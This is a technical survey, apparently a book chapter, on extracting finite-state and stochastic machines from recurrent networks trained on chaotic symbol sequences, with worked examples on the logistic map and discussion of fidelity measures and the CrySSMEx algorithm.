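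The fair coin's cross-entropy is one bit per symbol, whatever the sequence. The true sequence has one bit of entropy after a rise and none after a fall. The coin therefore uses one bit too many after each fall, which is one third of the time, for an average excess of 1/3 bit per symbol. It also generates three three-symbol words that the map never produces, each with probability 1/8. The alternator has the best possible tracking time, but it gives two rises in a row zero probability, so its cross-entropy becomes infinite the first time the map produces them.

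Which measure to use depends on what the rules are for. Tracking time suits a forecast from a known state, and next-symbol agreement suits a forecast that we correct at every step. For simulating typical behaviour, cross-entropy is the best choice, together with the divergence at a few word lengths to find where the errors are. For verification, the count of missing words matters most, however well the machine does on other measures. Differences in entropy can rule out a machine but can't establish that it is faithful. To find out whether the code itself has lost information, we need periodic orbits or the Lyapunov exponent, because every score in the table measures the machine only against the rise/fall sequence.

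### Sampling limits, baselines and size

For a real network, we must estimate all these quantities from a finite sequence. The left/right code at a = 4 has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 equally likely words of 17 symbols, and about 61,000 of them will be absent by chance from a sequence of 100,000 symbols. If we concluded that the map can't produce these words, they would appear to be spurious outputs of the fair coin, even though the coin is an exact model of this code. At 13 symbols there are 8,192 words, and each occurs about 12 times, enough to estimate its frequency roughly.

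Small samples also make a sequence look more predictable than it is. Scully, Neiman and Shilnikov (2021), in *Measuring chaos in the Lorenz and Rössler models*, correct for this with a standard formula, in which the observed entropy of words of a given length is too low by about

(M − 1)/(2N) nats,

where M is the number of distinct words and N the length of the sequence. With 100,000 symbols, the correction for ten-symbol words of the left/right code is only 0.007 bits. The formula is no longer reliable when M approaches N.

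Machines with many states can fit the same accidents. Suppose we use 100,000 symbols to fit a table that predicts each left/right symbol from the previous 16. Each of its 65,536 contexts occurs only about 1.5 times on average. The table would reach a cross-entropy of about 0.5 bits per symbol on the fitting data, although the true entropy rate is 1. In a new sequence, almost half of the 17-symbol words would be absent from the fitting data, and the table would give them probability 0 unless we corrected it. We therefore have to measure fidelity on a separate run of the network, from a starting state that the extractor did not use. If the machine is small, estimating cross-entropy takes much less data than estimating word frequencies. With 100,000 new symbols of the rise/fall code, the estimate of the fair coin's loss has a standard error of about 0.001 bits.

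Tables like this one are also the natural baseline. A Markov model of order k estimates the probability of the next symbol from the last k symbols:

q(s | last k symbols) = (times that s followed them) / (times that they occurred).

Fitting a Markov model requires no access to the network's internal state. If an extracted machine has no lower cross-entropy on new data than a Markov model of similar size, reading the network state has not improved prediction. For the rise/fall code, the order-0 model is the biased coin, which loses 0.252 bits, and the order-1 model is already the exact two-state machine. An extractor can do better where a few states summarise a long history. For example, if 1s occur only in runs of even length, a two-state machine can track the parity of the current run, but no Markov model of finite order is exact.

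Most of these scores tend to improve as a machine grows, so we should report them with the number of states. One way to combine score and size is to add a penalty of ½·log₂ N bits for each probability fitted to N symbols, a standard approximation from data compression. With 100,000 symbols, the penalty is 8.3 bits per probability. A Markov model of order 10 has 1,024 probabilities, which adds 0.085 bits per symbol. This penalty alone is larger than the 0.028 bits per symbol that the uneven two-state machine loses. The penalty reflects the length of the machine's description, but a person may find a hundred states too many to read even if the data easily justify them.

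### Models that produce continuous values

Some networks produce a series of real numbers, and we may want to compare the values without first turning them into symbols. State-space divergence divides the space into cells and compares how often the two series visit each one:

D = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of time that the network and the model spend in cell k. In practice we have to add a small constant to qₖ, since a single cell that the model never visits would make D infinite.

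A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. To compare two spectra, we can scale each to add up to 1 and calculate the Hellinger distance between them:

H = √(1 − Σ √(fₖ·gₖ)),

where fₖ and gₖ are their values at frequency k. H is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra that don't overlap. It detects a model that oscillates too fast or too slowly, even if it visits the right places.

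Both distances can be zero for a model with no dynamics. Suppose a model of the logistic map at a = 4 draws each value independently from the invariant distribution. It spends the right share of time in every cell, so D is zero. H is also zero, because successive values of the true orbit are uncorrelated and its spectrum is therefore flat, like that of independent draws. Pairs of successive values distinguish the two, since they lie on a parabola for the map but fill a square for the model.

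Scully and colleagues combined symbols with this kind of plot. They trained echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights are random and fixed and only the linear output is learned, to imitate two standard chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler. The Lorenz system's orbit circles one of two loops and switches between them irregularly, and they recorded one symbol for each turn. The Rössler system mostly spirals outwards near a plane and sometimes makes a large excursion, and they recorded low and high turning points. They compared each network with the system it was trained on, but the same measures would apply when comparing rules with a network.

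Scully and colleagues plotted the average information in the next symbol, H(n+1) − H(n), against word length n for the original and the copy. The Lorenz sequences had about 17,000 to 32,000 symbols, and the copies agreed closely with the originals in both chaotic and periodic regimes. Plots of each maximum of one variable against the next also matched well. But they note that at higher parameter values their left/right code for the Lorenz system is far from generating, so agreement there is weaker evidence.

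The Rössler system was much harder to copy. Many networks followed the original for a relatively long time but had the wrong statistics, and others fell into periodic cycles. Scully and colleagues therefore tried many random settings for an 80-unit network and ranked the results by the product of three errors: the squared error over the first 1,000 steps, the difference in word entropies for lengths 2 to 10, and the difference in Lempel–Ziv complexity. Lempel–Ziv complexity is s·log(N)/N, where N is the length of the sequence and s is the number of new substrings found when reading it from left to right. They then inspected the best 50 networks by eye and chose one.

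The chosen copy's entropies agreed closely with the original's on a much longer run, but this is partly a result of the selection, since the score included word entropies. Multiplying the errors also means that a very small error on one measure can hide large ones on the others. And over the same 9,968,000 time steps, the original gave 69,994 symbols and the copy 66,322, about 5 per cent fewer. Entropy per symbol doesn't depend on how fast the symbols arrive, so it could not reveal this difference. (Some of it may come from the smoothing used to find the copy's turning points.)

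Deciding how small a distance should be is also hard. In *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026) simulated a noisy Lorenz system repeatedly from the same starting point and compared one run with 25 others. Although the same equations produced every run, the divergences between their histograms ranged from close to zero to twice the average. A fixed threshold would have rejected some runs of the true system.

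One proposed test checks whether the data would look ordinary among the model's own runs. It makes a histogram of the data and one of each run. The data are typical in a bin if their histogram value there lies within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the middle half of the runs' values. The typicality index is the share of the data in typical bins. To pass, the index must be at least 0.95 or the lower limit of the runs' own normal range, whichever is lower. A sign test then checks whether the data lie above the median histogram about as often as below it.

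Capobianco and colleagues applied the test to a piecewise-linear recurrent network with 80 hidden units, trained on 20,000 steps of the noisy Lorenz system. They generated 120 runs (the paper also gives the number as 100). The data passed the test for all three variables, with typicality above 0.95, but the Kullback–Leibler divergences were too scattered to support any conclusion.

Like other histogram comparisons, the test ignores the order in which the values occur. The sign test also ignores the order of the bins, so it would accept data that were slightly too high throughout the left half of the histogram and too low throughout the right. In trials with a simple noisy oscillator, the test accepted models with somewhat different parameters and, at very low noise, rejected the true system.

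An unusual sample can make the test even less reliable. Capobianco and colleagues picked an atypical orbit from 300 runs of the oscillator and trained a network on it. When they used that orbit as the data, the test rejected the oscillator that had produced it and, for most numbers of runs, accepted the network.

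## Probabilistic machines from networks trained on chaotic sequences

A stochastic machine only has to produce the right words with the right frequencies, not follow a particular orbit. Two states are enough to do this exactly for the rise/fall code. In *Extracting finite-state representations from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences*, Tiňo and Köteleš (1999) extracted stochastic machines from networks that had each learned from a single long chaotic sequence.

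### From a sequence to a network to a machine

The network reads the sequence one symbol at a time and learns to predict the next one. It has one output for each possible symbol, and we scale these outputs to add up to 1 and use them as probabilities. We generate a sequence by drawing a symbol from these probabilities, feeding it back as the next input and repeating. The state map is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the draws.

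To build a machine, we run the trained network over the training sequence again, record its state after every symbol and divide the recorded states into regions. Tiňo and Vojtek (1998), in *Modeling Complex Symbolic Sequences with Neural Based Systems*, used a self-organising map for this step. We then count how often each region i leads to each next symbol s and next region j, and divide by the number of visits to i:

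P(s, j | i) = n(i, s, j) / n(i).

Suppose the network visits a region 1,000 times. A rise keeps it in the region 480 times and takes it to a second region 20 times, and a fall takes it to a third region 500 times. The machine state for the first region then has three transitions, with probabilities 0.48, 0.02 and 0.5. The network's exact state determines which region a rise leads to, but the machine selects one at random, so it can produce sequences of moves that the network never would.

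Tiňo and Köteleš generated sequences from the trained networks and the machines extracted from them, then used entropy and cross-entropy to compare these with the training sequence. They used two training sequences whose epsilon-machines differed in size and structure. The extracted machines reflected this difference in complexity, and their scores were "comparable or even better" relative to the networks' scores.

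In an earlier version of this work, Tiňo and Vojtek (1997), in *Extracting stochastic machines from recurrent neural networks trained on complex symbolic sequences*, compared the generated sequences by their entropy spectra. They also computed spectra directly from the machines. The usual way to do this is to raise every transition probability to the power β, arrange the results in a matrix with one row and one column per state, and find its largest eigenvalue ρ(β). The spectrum is then

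K(β) = log₂ ρ(β) / (1 − β).

For the exact rise/fall machine, the matrix has rows (2^−β, 2^−β) and (1, 0), so ρ is the positive solution of ρ² = 2^−β·(ρ + 1). At β = 2 this gives ρ = 0.640 and K = 0.643, the value we found earlier from the words. The formula holds only if the current state and symbol determine the next state. Otherwise several paths can produce the same word, and the matrix counts them separately.

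A spectrum computed this way has no sampling error. It covers words of every length, including those too rare to appear in a generated sequence, so it describes the machine's long-term behaviour. Tiňo and Vojtek use it to study how the machines generalise beyond their training data.

### Why squared error barely moves

Tiňo and Köteleš found that training left the mean squared error of the network's outputs virtually unchanged, although the network was learning a lot about the sequence. One reason is that much of the error is unavoidable. If the next symbol is a 1 with probability p and the network outputs y, the expected squared error is

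p·(1 − y)² + (1 − p)·y².

This error is smallest when y = p, where it equals p·(1 − p). Even a network that outputs every probability exactly has this error. For the left/right code at a = 4, p is always ½, so a perfect model and a model that always outputs ½ both have an error of 0.25. For the rise/fall code, the error falls from 0.222 for the biased coin to 0.167 for the exact machine.

The improvement is much smaller when the structure appears only in rare contexts. In a sequence of fair coin flips where five 1s in a row are always followed by a 0, the restriction applies at one step in 63, so learning it reduces the squared error only from 0.25 to 0.246. Cross-entropy falls by the same proportion, from 1 bit to 0.984. Yet if a model hasn't learned the restriction, more than half of its 100-symbol strings will contain six 1s in a row, which the restriction forbids. The difference is therefore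 easiest to see in the generated words. Tiňo and Köteleš also examined the generated sequences in more detail and devised a way to draw which words occur.

Squared error also puts only a small penalty on giving an impossible symbol a low probability. If a network gives such a symbol a probability of 0.05, the squared error is 0.0025, which is 1 per cent of the error on a fair coin flip. The cross-entropy of the same prediction is 0.074 bits, or about 7 per cent of the one bit for a coin flip. A network can therefore learn to rule out a symbol with little change in its squared error.

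### How a machine can beat its network

The machine can model the data better than the network it summarizes because its probabilities come from counts on the training sequence, not from the network's outputs. The network only determines how histories are grouped.

Suppose a network trained on the rise/fall code assigns a probability of 0.02 to a second fall in a row. A sigmoid output unit can't make this probability exactly zero, because its value always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Falls make up about a third of the moves, so the network will generate roughly seven impossible pairs of falls in every 1,000 moves. A machine with separate states for "after a rise" and "after a fall" will generate none, because the training data contained none.

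This machine is more accurate than the network but less faithful to it, because it lacks words that the network produces. The comparison with the training sequence measures accuracy, so it shows only that the machines matched or beat their networks in accuracy. To measure fidelity, we would let the network generate two sequences, count transitions in one and score the machine on the other.

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková later kept a network's state map but replaced its output layer. They divided the network's states into regions with k-means and used the frequency of each next symbol in a region as its predicted probability. The resulting "neural prediction machine" still carries the network's exact state from one step to the next and uses the regions only to look up probabilities, so it is not a finite-state machine. For trained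 networks, it predicted about as well as the original output layer. Because the method doesn't depend on that layer, it can also be used to test how good the grouping of states was before training.

### Clusters that need no training

A single unit with fixed weights is enough to show why this matters. Let

h(t) = ½·h(t−1) + ½·u(t),

where u is 0 for a rise and 1 for a fall, and start from h = 0. We then feed in the rise/fall sequence of the logistic map at a = 4. After a rise, h lies between 0 and 1/3. After a fall, it lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The averages of the two groups are 0.2 and 0.6, so k-means with two centres can separate them perfectly. If we count what follows each group, we get a rise or a fall with equal probability after the first and always a rise after the second. This is the exact two-state machine, extracted from a network that has learned nothing.

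The architecture and the data, rather than anything the network learned, may therefore best explain why an extracted machine is good. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland first reported that recurrent networks form clusters before training, and Kolen's random network had clusters that matched the Reber grammar. Christiansen and Chater called this tendency to form clusters before training "architectural bias".

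Tiňo and colleagues attribute this to the network's small weights, which make it contract, so that histories ending in the same symbols leave it in nearby states. In their experiments, the weights started between −0.5 and 0.5, and the logistic sigmoid has a slope of at most ¼. For 16 units, these values typically give a contraction factor a little below 0.6, so each shared symbol reduces the distance between the states by at least 40 per cent.

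Clustering then determines how many past symbols each region reflects. If many histories in the data share a long ending, their states crowd together, and k-means places several centres among them, producing small regions that distinguish longer histories. Where the states are sparse, one region may cover every history that ends in the same one or two symbols. The result resembles a variable-length Markov model, which uses a longer context for some histories than for others. But a variable-length Markov model extends a context only if the extra symbol changes the prediction enough, while k-means extends it wherever histories are common, whether or not that improves the prediction.

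### What training adds

Tiňo and colleagues measured the effect using 10,000 changes in the intensity of a real laser in a chaotic regime. They represented each change by one of four symbols, for a large or small increase or decrease. They used the first 8,000 symbols for training and the last 2,000 for testing.

They also made the same comparison using a language that no finite memory can handle. The first half of each string is any mixture of 1s and 2s, and the second half repeats it in reverse, with a 3 for each 1 and a 4 for each 2, as in 122443. Once the second half has begun, a model that remembers the whole first half can predict the rest of the string with certainty. This sequence isn't chaotic, but it requires a network to learn more than recent symbols.

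The table gives cross-entropy on test data in bits per symbol. Tiňo and colleagues use base-4 logarithms, so their figures are half as large. The network results are averages over ten runs with 16 recurrent units, and no model had more than 300 regions or contexts.

| Model | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Regions of the untrained network, with counts | 0.34 | 1.36 |
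| Regions of the trained network, with counts | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Trained network's own outputs | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Best possible | unknown | 0.95 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained network already predicts better than the Markov model, and training gains only another 0.06 bits. If we had seen only the trained result, we might have credited the network with discovering the structure of the laser's chaos. Even the small gain may be slightly overstated, because Tiňo and colleagues used the training settings that gave the networks their best overall performance and monitored the test scores during training. On the nested language, training gains 0.34 bits and closes more than four fifths of the gap between the untrained network and the best possible score, so the trained network has clearly learned something that the architecture didn't supply.

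Tiňo and colleagues conclude that we should always compare a trained network with two baselines, a variable-length Markov model and a prediction machine extracted from the network before training. The same control applies to finite-state machines. We would extract one machine before training and one after, with the same number of regions and the same training sequence for the counts, and compare them on new data. Only the difference in their performance is evidence of learning. The untrained network should start from small weights, because a network with large random weights may be chaotic, which would make it too weak a baseline.

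We can't infer directly from the laser result how well a finite-state machine extracted from an untrained network would do. A prediction machine tracks the exact network state, while a finite-state machine tracks only the region containing it, so the finite-state machine usually loses some accuracy at each transition. In a contracting network this loss shrinks as the regions become finer, because the most recent symbols are enough to approximate the state.

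Two models can have similar scores but very different structures. In the earlier example, 1s occur only in runs of even length. Suppose the two-state machine for this sequence chooses between 0 and 1 with equal probability whenever the current run is even. A model with a memory of 2m symbols loses track of the parity only when all of them are 1s, which happens a fraction 1/2ᵐ of the time. Its average loss is 0.252/2ᵐ bits per symbol. With ten symbols of memory the loss is only 0.008 bits, and a variable-length model needs 11 contexts to achieve this. A trained network that had found the two-state rule would therefore barely outscore an untrained one, although its machine would be much simpler and correct for runs of any length. It therefore makes sense to compare the smallest machines that reach a given score, as well as the scores at a given size.

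When we know a sequence's minimal machine in advance, as we do here, we can also check how close a network comes to the best possible prediction. Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in the preprint of *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, did this for a large collection of small stochastic machines, testing generalised linear models, reservoir computers (networks whose recurrent weights stay fixed, like the echo state networks above) and LSTMs. LSTMs did best, but all three could fall short of the maximum predictive accuracy by as much as 50 per cent after training, and typically by about 5 per cent when optimised. Existing methods that infer the causal states directly from the sequence reached the maximum with far less data. (In the version published in 2022, LSTMs no longer had the highest predictive accuracy when data were scarce.) If the aim is to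 model the sequence and the minimal machine is small, it may be better to infer the machine directly from the data, without a network. Extraction is still useful when we want to understand the network itself.

### A network that imitates chance by chaos

The networks described so far generate random sequences only because each symbol is sampled from their outputs. Tani and Fukumura (1995), in *Embedding a Grammatical Description in Deterministic Chaos*, asked whether a deterministic network could imitate a random process without sampling or input. Their target was a three-state stochastic machine that emits a 1, then a 0, then either symbol with equal probability, and repeats. The network had three state units, four hidden units and one output, which they read as a 1 if it was at least 0.5.

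A sample of 204 symbols was cut into windows of 12, and the network was trained on all of them together. Every window shared the same weights, but training also found a separate starting state for each. The windows had to be short because a chaotic network's output would soon diverge from a long target sequence, even with the best possible weights.

The network became chaotic in stages over 20,000 training iterations. At first it settled at a fixed point with an output near 0.5. After 1,570 iterations it switched abruptly to a cycle of three outputs, roughly 1, 0 and 0.5. The cycle began to lengthen at iteration 11,950 and had 36 steps just before chaos began. The largest Lyapunov exponent became positive at iteration 15,102. The sequences at that point obeyed the grammar, but the symbols that should have been random were strongly biased and depended on the distant past. By iteration 16,600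 the sequences looked very close to the target's. Tani and Fukumura judged this by inspection, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of word frequencies.

The network can reduce its squared error by going beyond the three-step cycle. A constant output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The cycle 1, 0, 0.5 predicts two of every three symbols correctly and has an average error of 0.083. No fixed cycle of three outputs can do much better, because each window contains four random symbols that differ between windows. But training can set the starting state separately for each window, so the network can reduce the error further by storing the four symbols in that state and reading them out one at a time.

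Chaos provides a way to read them out. After training, the network's states lay on three short curves and cycled through them in order. The output was always 1 on the first curve and always 0 on the second, and it varied continuously from 0 to 1 along the third. The moves from the third curve to the first and from the first to the second were one-to-one. From the second to the third, the network stretched the curve and folded it in the middle, so two points could land in the same place.

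Viewed every third step, the position on the third curve therefore follows a one-humped map, much like the logistic map. In an idealised version, this would be the tent map with the output threshold at the fold. The starting position would then determine all the later random symbols, as the binary digits of θ did for the left/right code. Storing four of them would require a starting position accurate to 1/16 of the curve. A window of 60 symbols contains 20 random ones, so it would require accuracy to about a millionth of the curve, which is why long windows are hard to learn. The idealised network has an entropy rate of 1/3 bit per symbol, the same as the target, and a Lyapunov exponent of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 per step.

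The real network's threshold may not be at the fold. If it isn't, some combinations of random symbols may be too common or missing, for the same reason that a misplaced threshold changes the words of the tent map. An extractor would have to check this by counting words that span several cycles, since 0 and 1 could be equally frequent in the third position even with a misplaced threshold.

A stochastic machine is the natural description of this network. An extractor that assigns one region to each curve produces a machine with three states, fixed transitions between them and a random output in the third state. This machine has the same form as the one that produced the training data. A deterministic machine would need many more states to follow the output even for a limited time.

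The three-state machine discards the information in the network's exact position. In the idealised case, it predicts 5/6 of all symbols correctly when we correct it at every step. If we align it with the start of a cycle and let it run uncorrected, it gets five symbols right on average before its first error. An observer who also knew the position on the third curve to within 1/1,024 could predict the next ten random symbols and the symbols between them, about 30 in all. To build that knowledge into a machine, we would have to split the third curve into 1,024 regions. Whether to use three states or more than a thousand depends on whether we want to describe the grammar or forecast the symbols.

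Learning to be chaotic was slow and unreliable. When Tani and Fukumura repeated the experiment with other initial weights, only about half the runs converged, and faster learning made convergence less likely. Networks that successfully learned other simple stochastic machines also became chaotic, but the attractor's dimension varied with the target and the initial weights. Two networks with quite different internal motion can therefore yield the same small machine, so agreement between extracted machines is weak evidence that the networks work in the same way. Tani and Fukumura did not try grammars that need infinitely many states, but they suggest that a network might represent these only near the onset of chaos.

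*Learning to Imitate Stochastic Time Series in a Compositional Way by Chaos* (Namikawa and Tani, 2010) extended the idea from single symbols to whole movements. Several expert networks each learned to trace one closed curve, and a gating network learned when to switch between them. The training data switched between curves according to a Markov chain, and the gating network imitated this switching through chaotic dynamics. A rule extractor could describe such a system at two levels, with a small stochastic machine for the order of the curves and a continuous rule for the motion along each one.

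## Refining a machine step by step

In the extraction methods described so far, the observer usually chooses the number of regions in advance. Jacobsson's Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor (CrySSMEx, 2006) starts with one region and splits it only where the extracted machine's behavior is uncertain.

### Splitting and merging

CrySSMEx works from a recording of the network in use. Each entry holds a network state, the input that followed, the resulting output and the next network state. The user chooses only how to turn outputs into symbols. The algorithm makes no random choices, so the same recording and choice of symbols always give the same machine.

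1. Put all the network states in one region and count the outputs that follow each input. This gives a stochastic machine with one state.
2. For each machine state, find the input after which the output is most uncertain, measured by its entropy. If every output is certain but some successors are not, find the input with the most uncertain successor instead.
3. Take the network states in that region that received this input, and label each with the output or successor that followed. Split the region so that states with different labels end up in different parts.
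4. Count the transitions again to rebuild the machine, then merge any machine states that appear equivalent.
5. Stop if the machine is deterministic, so that no state and input have more than one recorded output or successor. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

To split a region, CrySSMEx averages the network states under each label and assigns every state in the region to the nearest average. It keeps splitting any part that contains more than one label, and at the end it joins the parts that share a label. In the logistic map at a = 4 with rise/fall output, for example, the values that rise average about 0.29 and those that fall average about 0.91, so the first boundary is halfway between, at 0.60. The correct boundary is 0.75, so the values between 0.60 and 0.75 are on the wrong side, and further splits move them to the correct side.

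This partly answers Kolen's objection that extraction methods group network states by position. CrySSMEx uses position to draw the boundaries, but it decides which states to separate based on what happens next. A region can therefore consist of several pieces that are far apart.

Some combinations of machine state and input never occur in the recording. CrySSMEx leaves these transitions out, so its machines are "substochastic", meaning that their probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose an input b leaves a machine in state 1 with probability 0.9 and takes it to state 2 with probability 0.1, and the recording has no b input while the machine is in state 2. After ten b's from state 1, the probabilities add up to only 0.39. The missing 0.61 is the probability that the machine has reached a combination that the recording doesn't contain.

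### A language with three words

Jacobsson first tested CrySSMEx on a small language introduced by Elman, which consists of the words "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. He trained a network with two hidden units to predict the next letter. The vowels are predictable but the consonants are not, so he used one output symbol, C, whenever the network predicted a consonant.

In the one-state machine, the inputs b, d, g and a each always produce the same output. After an i, the output is i half the time and C half the time, giving one bit of uncertainty. After a u, it is u two thirds of the time and C one third, giving 0.92 bits. CrySSMEx therefore began with i and separated the network states in which another i would complete the word from those in which it would not.

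The second iteration did the same for u. It produced three machine states, two of which appeared equivalent, so the algorithm merged them. Every output was now certain, but from one of the two remaining states, a u could lead to either state. The third iteration split that state, which made the machine deterministic. The machine's three states correspond to having three, two and one u left in the word "guuu".

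Jacobsson and Ziemke had earlier applied the grid search of Giles and colleagues to the same language. The search produced many states that the network never visits when it reads these words.

The three-state machine reproduces the network exactly on the recorded text. It also gives an output for an endless run of i's, which the text never contained, and that output may not match the network's.

### A thousand units and a single variable

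Jacobsson then tested a much larger network, with 1,000 recurrent units and more than a million weights. He left it untrained, with random weights between −0.01 and 0.01, and fed it a random sequence of 10,000 zeros and ones. The output symbol showed whether the activation of the output unit had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The recording took up more than 230 megabytes, but after six iterations CrySSMEx produced a deterministic machine with 19 states that matched the network on the entire recording.

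This was easy because the weights were small. If they are spread evenly over their range, a matrix of this size typically multiplies a vector's length by at most about 0.37. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is at most ¼, so each step shrinks the difference between two network states to less than a tenth of its size, and a machine with a short memory can follow the network. When Jacobsson tried larger random weights, the machines grew, and some showed no sign of stopping.

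For his chaotic test he used the logistic map, not a trained network. He ran the map for 100,000 steps to let it settle, then recorded another 100,000. The map has no input, and the output symbols again marked a rise, a fall or no change. When the orbit settled into a cycle, the machines were tiny. At a = 3.5 the orbit cycles through four values, but it alternately rises and falls, so two states were enough.

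Jacobsson then tried six chaotic cases, with a equal to 3.7, 3.75, 3.8, 3.9, 3.95 and 4.0. CrySSMEx did not reach a deterministic machine for any of them, so he compared the machines from successive iterations. He started each machine in the region that contained the map's current value and measured its tracking time, which generally rose with more iterations. But the number of states grew exponentially, and faster for larger a. The number of states per correctly predicted symbol also grew exponentially. He followed the runs for up to 20 iterations, except at a = 4.0, where he stopped at iteration 15 for lack of memory.

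At a = 3.85, however, three states predicted the symbols indefinitely. Jacobsson does not explain this result, but we can see why from the orbit, which visits three narrow bands in turn, at about 0.14 to 0.16, 0.46 to 0.52 and 0.957 to 0.963. It therefore repeatedly rises twice and then falls, wherever it lies within each band. Because of such cases, as Jacobsson points out, difficulty does not increase steadily with a.

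### Determinism as a goal

We can work out what CrySSMEx would do at a = 4 with unlimited data. It would start with the one-state machine, which is the biased coin. The first iteration would split the values at 0.75 into those about to rise and those about to fall, which already gives the exact two-state machine for the rise/fall code.

The machine isn't deterministic, though, because a value that rises can then rise again or fall. The second iteration therefore splits these values at 0.25. Those below 0.25 rise twice, and those between 0.25 and 0.75 rise and then fall. After n iterations, each region contains the values that share their next n moves, so the machine has one state for each possible word of length n.

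| Iteration | Machine states | Bits lost per symbol, given only past symbols | Symbols certain to be right from a matched start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.252 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 144 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 1,597 | 0 | 15 |

After the first iteration, the machine's statistics can't improve. Each further iteration adds one symbol to the forecast and multiplies the number of states by about 1.6. Making the longer forecast requires reading the map's value at the start. For anyone who knows only the past symbols, the 1,597-state machine predicts no better than the two-state one.

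Merging does not undo these splits, because two regions with different next moves are not equivalent, however random the symbol sequence looks. Epsilon-machines avoid this growth because they group histories of symbols rather than network states.

With a finite recording, the process would eventually end, but only once the machine had accounted for every recorded step, and by then it would largely be a copy of the data. The data would become sparse long before that. At iteration 15, only about four of the 100,000 recorded values would fall in the region of values that are about to rise fifteen times in a row.

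A deterministic machine is a sensible goal for the 1,000-unit network, but not for a chaotic map whose output depends on the chaos. CrySSMEx cannot detect when a transition will stay random no matter how finely it divides the states.

### Small samples and uncertain merges

Some of the algorithm's faults are unrelated to chaos. Jacobsson took 100 small networks that could predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. He recorded each on 200 strings of every length from one to ten a's. Every extraction succeeded in nine or ten iterations and gave an 11-state machine. A grid usually needed at least 40 × 40 cells to match the same networks, and gave 25 to 70 states. But the 11-state machines came in two types, 90 of one and 10 of the other, even though all the networks gave the same outputs on the recorded strings. Jacobsson thinks the networks' internal dynamics probably differed.

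When he recorded only ten strings of each length, CrySSMEx sometimes looped. A merge would undo an earlier split, the next split would undo the merge, and the same machine would reappear a few iterations later. His program now stops when this happens. It can also skip the merge, and then it finishes with a correct machine that has more than 11 states.

Jacobsson also recorded some networks on longer strings. Extraction still worked for networks that made no errors on these strings, but when a network's errors depended on the input in a complicated way, the extracted machine sometimes kept growing. He suggests that such networks may be chaotic, but he did not measure their Lyapunov exponents.

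Merging is difficult because of gaps in the recording. CrySSMEx treats two machine states as compatible, meaning possibly equivalent, if no recorded input shows a difference between them. State 2 may then be compatible with both state 1 and state 3, even though 1 and 3 differ, if state 2 never received the input that distinguishes them. Jacobsson chose a cautious rule that merges states only if they are compatible with exactly the same set of states, so it would merge none of these three. He describes the rule as one of several possibilities and has no proof that the equivalence test always works.

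The test has another weakness for stochastic machines because, as Jacobsson writes it, two states must have exactly equal output probabilities at every step to be merged. If two states both lead to a rise with a true probability of ½, but the recorded frequencies are 0.498 and 0.503, the test would keep them apart. CrySSMEx is therefore better at merging states whose outcomes are certain than states whose outcomes are random, and in chaotic systems many outcomes look random.

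CrySSMEx also chooses where to split by a rule of thumb. It uses only one input symbol per region, although another symbol, or several together, might give better boundaries. It also treats an input that never occurred in a region as having no uncertainty, so a machine can count as deterministic because the recording is too short to reveal its conflicts.

### Attaching outputs to states

In the original version of CrySSMEx, outputs belong to transitions. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe a variant that attaches outputs to states. This suits networks whose output is a function of their current state, and they expect it to give more readable and compact machines, but whether it does depends on the task. For the language of "ba", "dii" and "guuu", a machine with outputs on its states would need seven states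 instead of three, because states that predict different letters could no longer be merged.

They applied the variant to an echo state network with 1,000 fixed recurrent units that had learned to predict the next word in simple English sentences. The recording contained 200 new sentences, such as "boys that see girl like woman". The output symbol was the type of word that the network predicted as most likely, such as a noun or a plural verb. After one iteration, the machine had five states and showed that the network almost always predicted "that" after a noun. Because "that" is always grammatical there, this explains how the network avoided errors on sentences unlike its training sentences.

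CrySSMEx took 38 iterations to produce a deterministic machine. The network's predictions were all grammatical, but several continuations were often correct, and the later machines needed many states to describe which one the network predicted. Some of these states were based on very few observations, since the algorithm doesn't account for how often a transition occurs.

The variant also merges states more freely. If state 1 is compatible with state 2 and state 2 with state 3, it merges all three, even if 1 and 3 differ. This worked in their experiment, but Jacobsson and colleagues point out that a state with no recorded transitions out of it can be compatible with every other state, which could cause the whole machine to collapse into a single state.

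### When growth does not mean chaos

*Sentence-processing in echo state networks* (Frank and Jacobsson, 2010) compared two networks that had the same 100 recurrent units and random connections, and differed only in their input weights. In one network, the input weights reflected which words tended to follow each other in the training text. The other used the same weights in shuffled order. Each network processed 5,400 sentences, half of them with nouns in roles they never had in training.

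The first network gave a deterministic machine with six states after three iterations, and it made no grammatical errors. The second gave a machine with three states after one iteration, seven after two and 190 after twelve, when it became deterministic. The first network places words of the same type close together in its state space. In the second, states that should behave alike are scattered, so CrySSMEx needs many more splits to describe the network's behaviour, including its errors. Frank and Jacobsson write that CrySSMEx "will blindly keep refining" because it has no information about which behaviour is wanted.

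Chaos probably doesn't explain the 190 states. The largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix had a magnitude of 0.95, and a random matrix like this typically stretches a vector by a factor of at most about two. Since the slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼, each step should shrink differences between states to about half their size or less. Both networks would then contract, but only one gave a large machine.

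Frank and Jacobsson also state that a chaotic network with one unit needs more machine states than a very large network that isn't chaotic. This is true of the logistic map at a = 4 and Jacobsson's 1,000-unit network, but not in general, since two states are enough for the chaotic map at a = 3.6.

### Choosing when to stop

Jacobsson suggests limiting the number of iterations or machine states, or stopping when further refinement barely improves prediction. The last rule needs care for a chaotic system. At a = 4, each iteration lets the machine predict one more symbol with certainty, so the improvement per iteration never declines. The improvement per added state does decline, so it is the better quantity to monitor.

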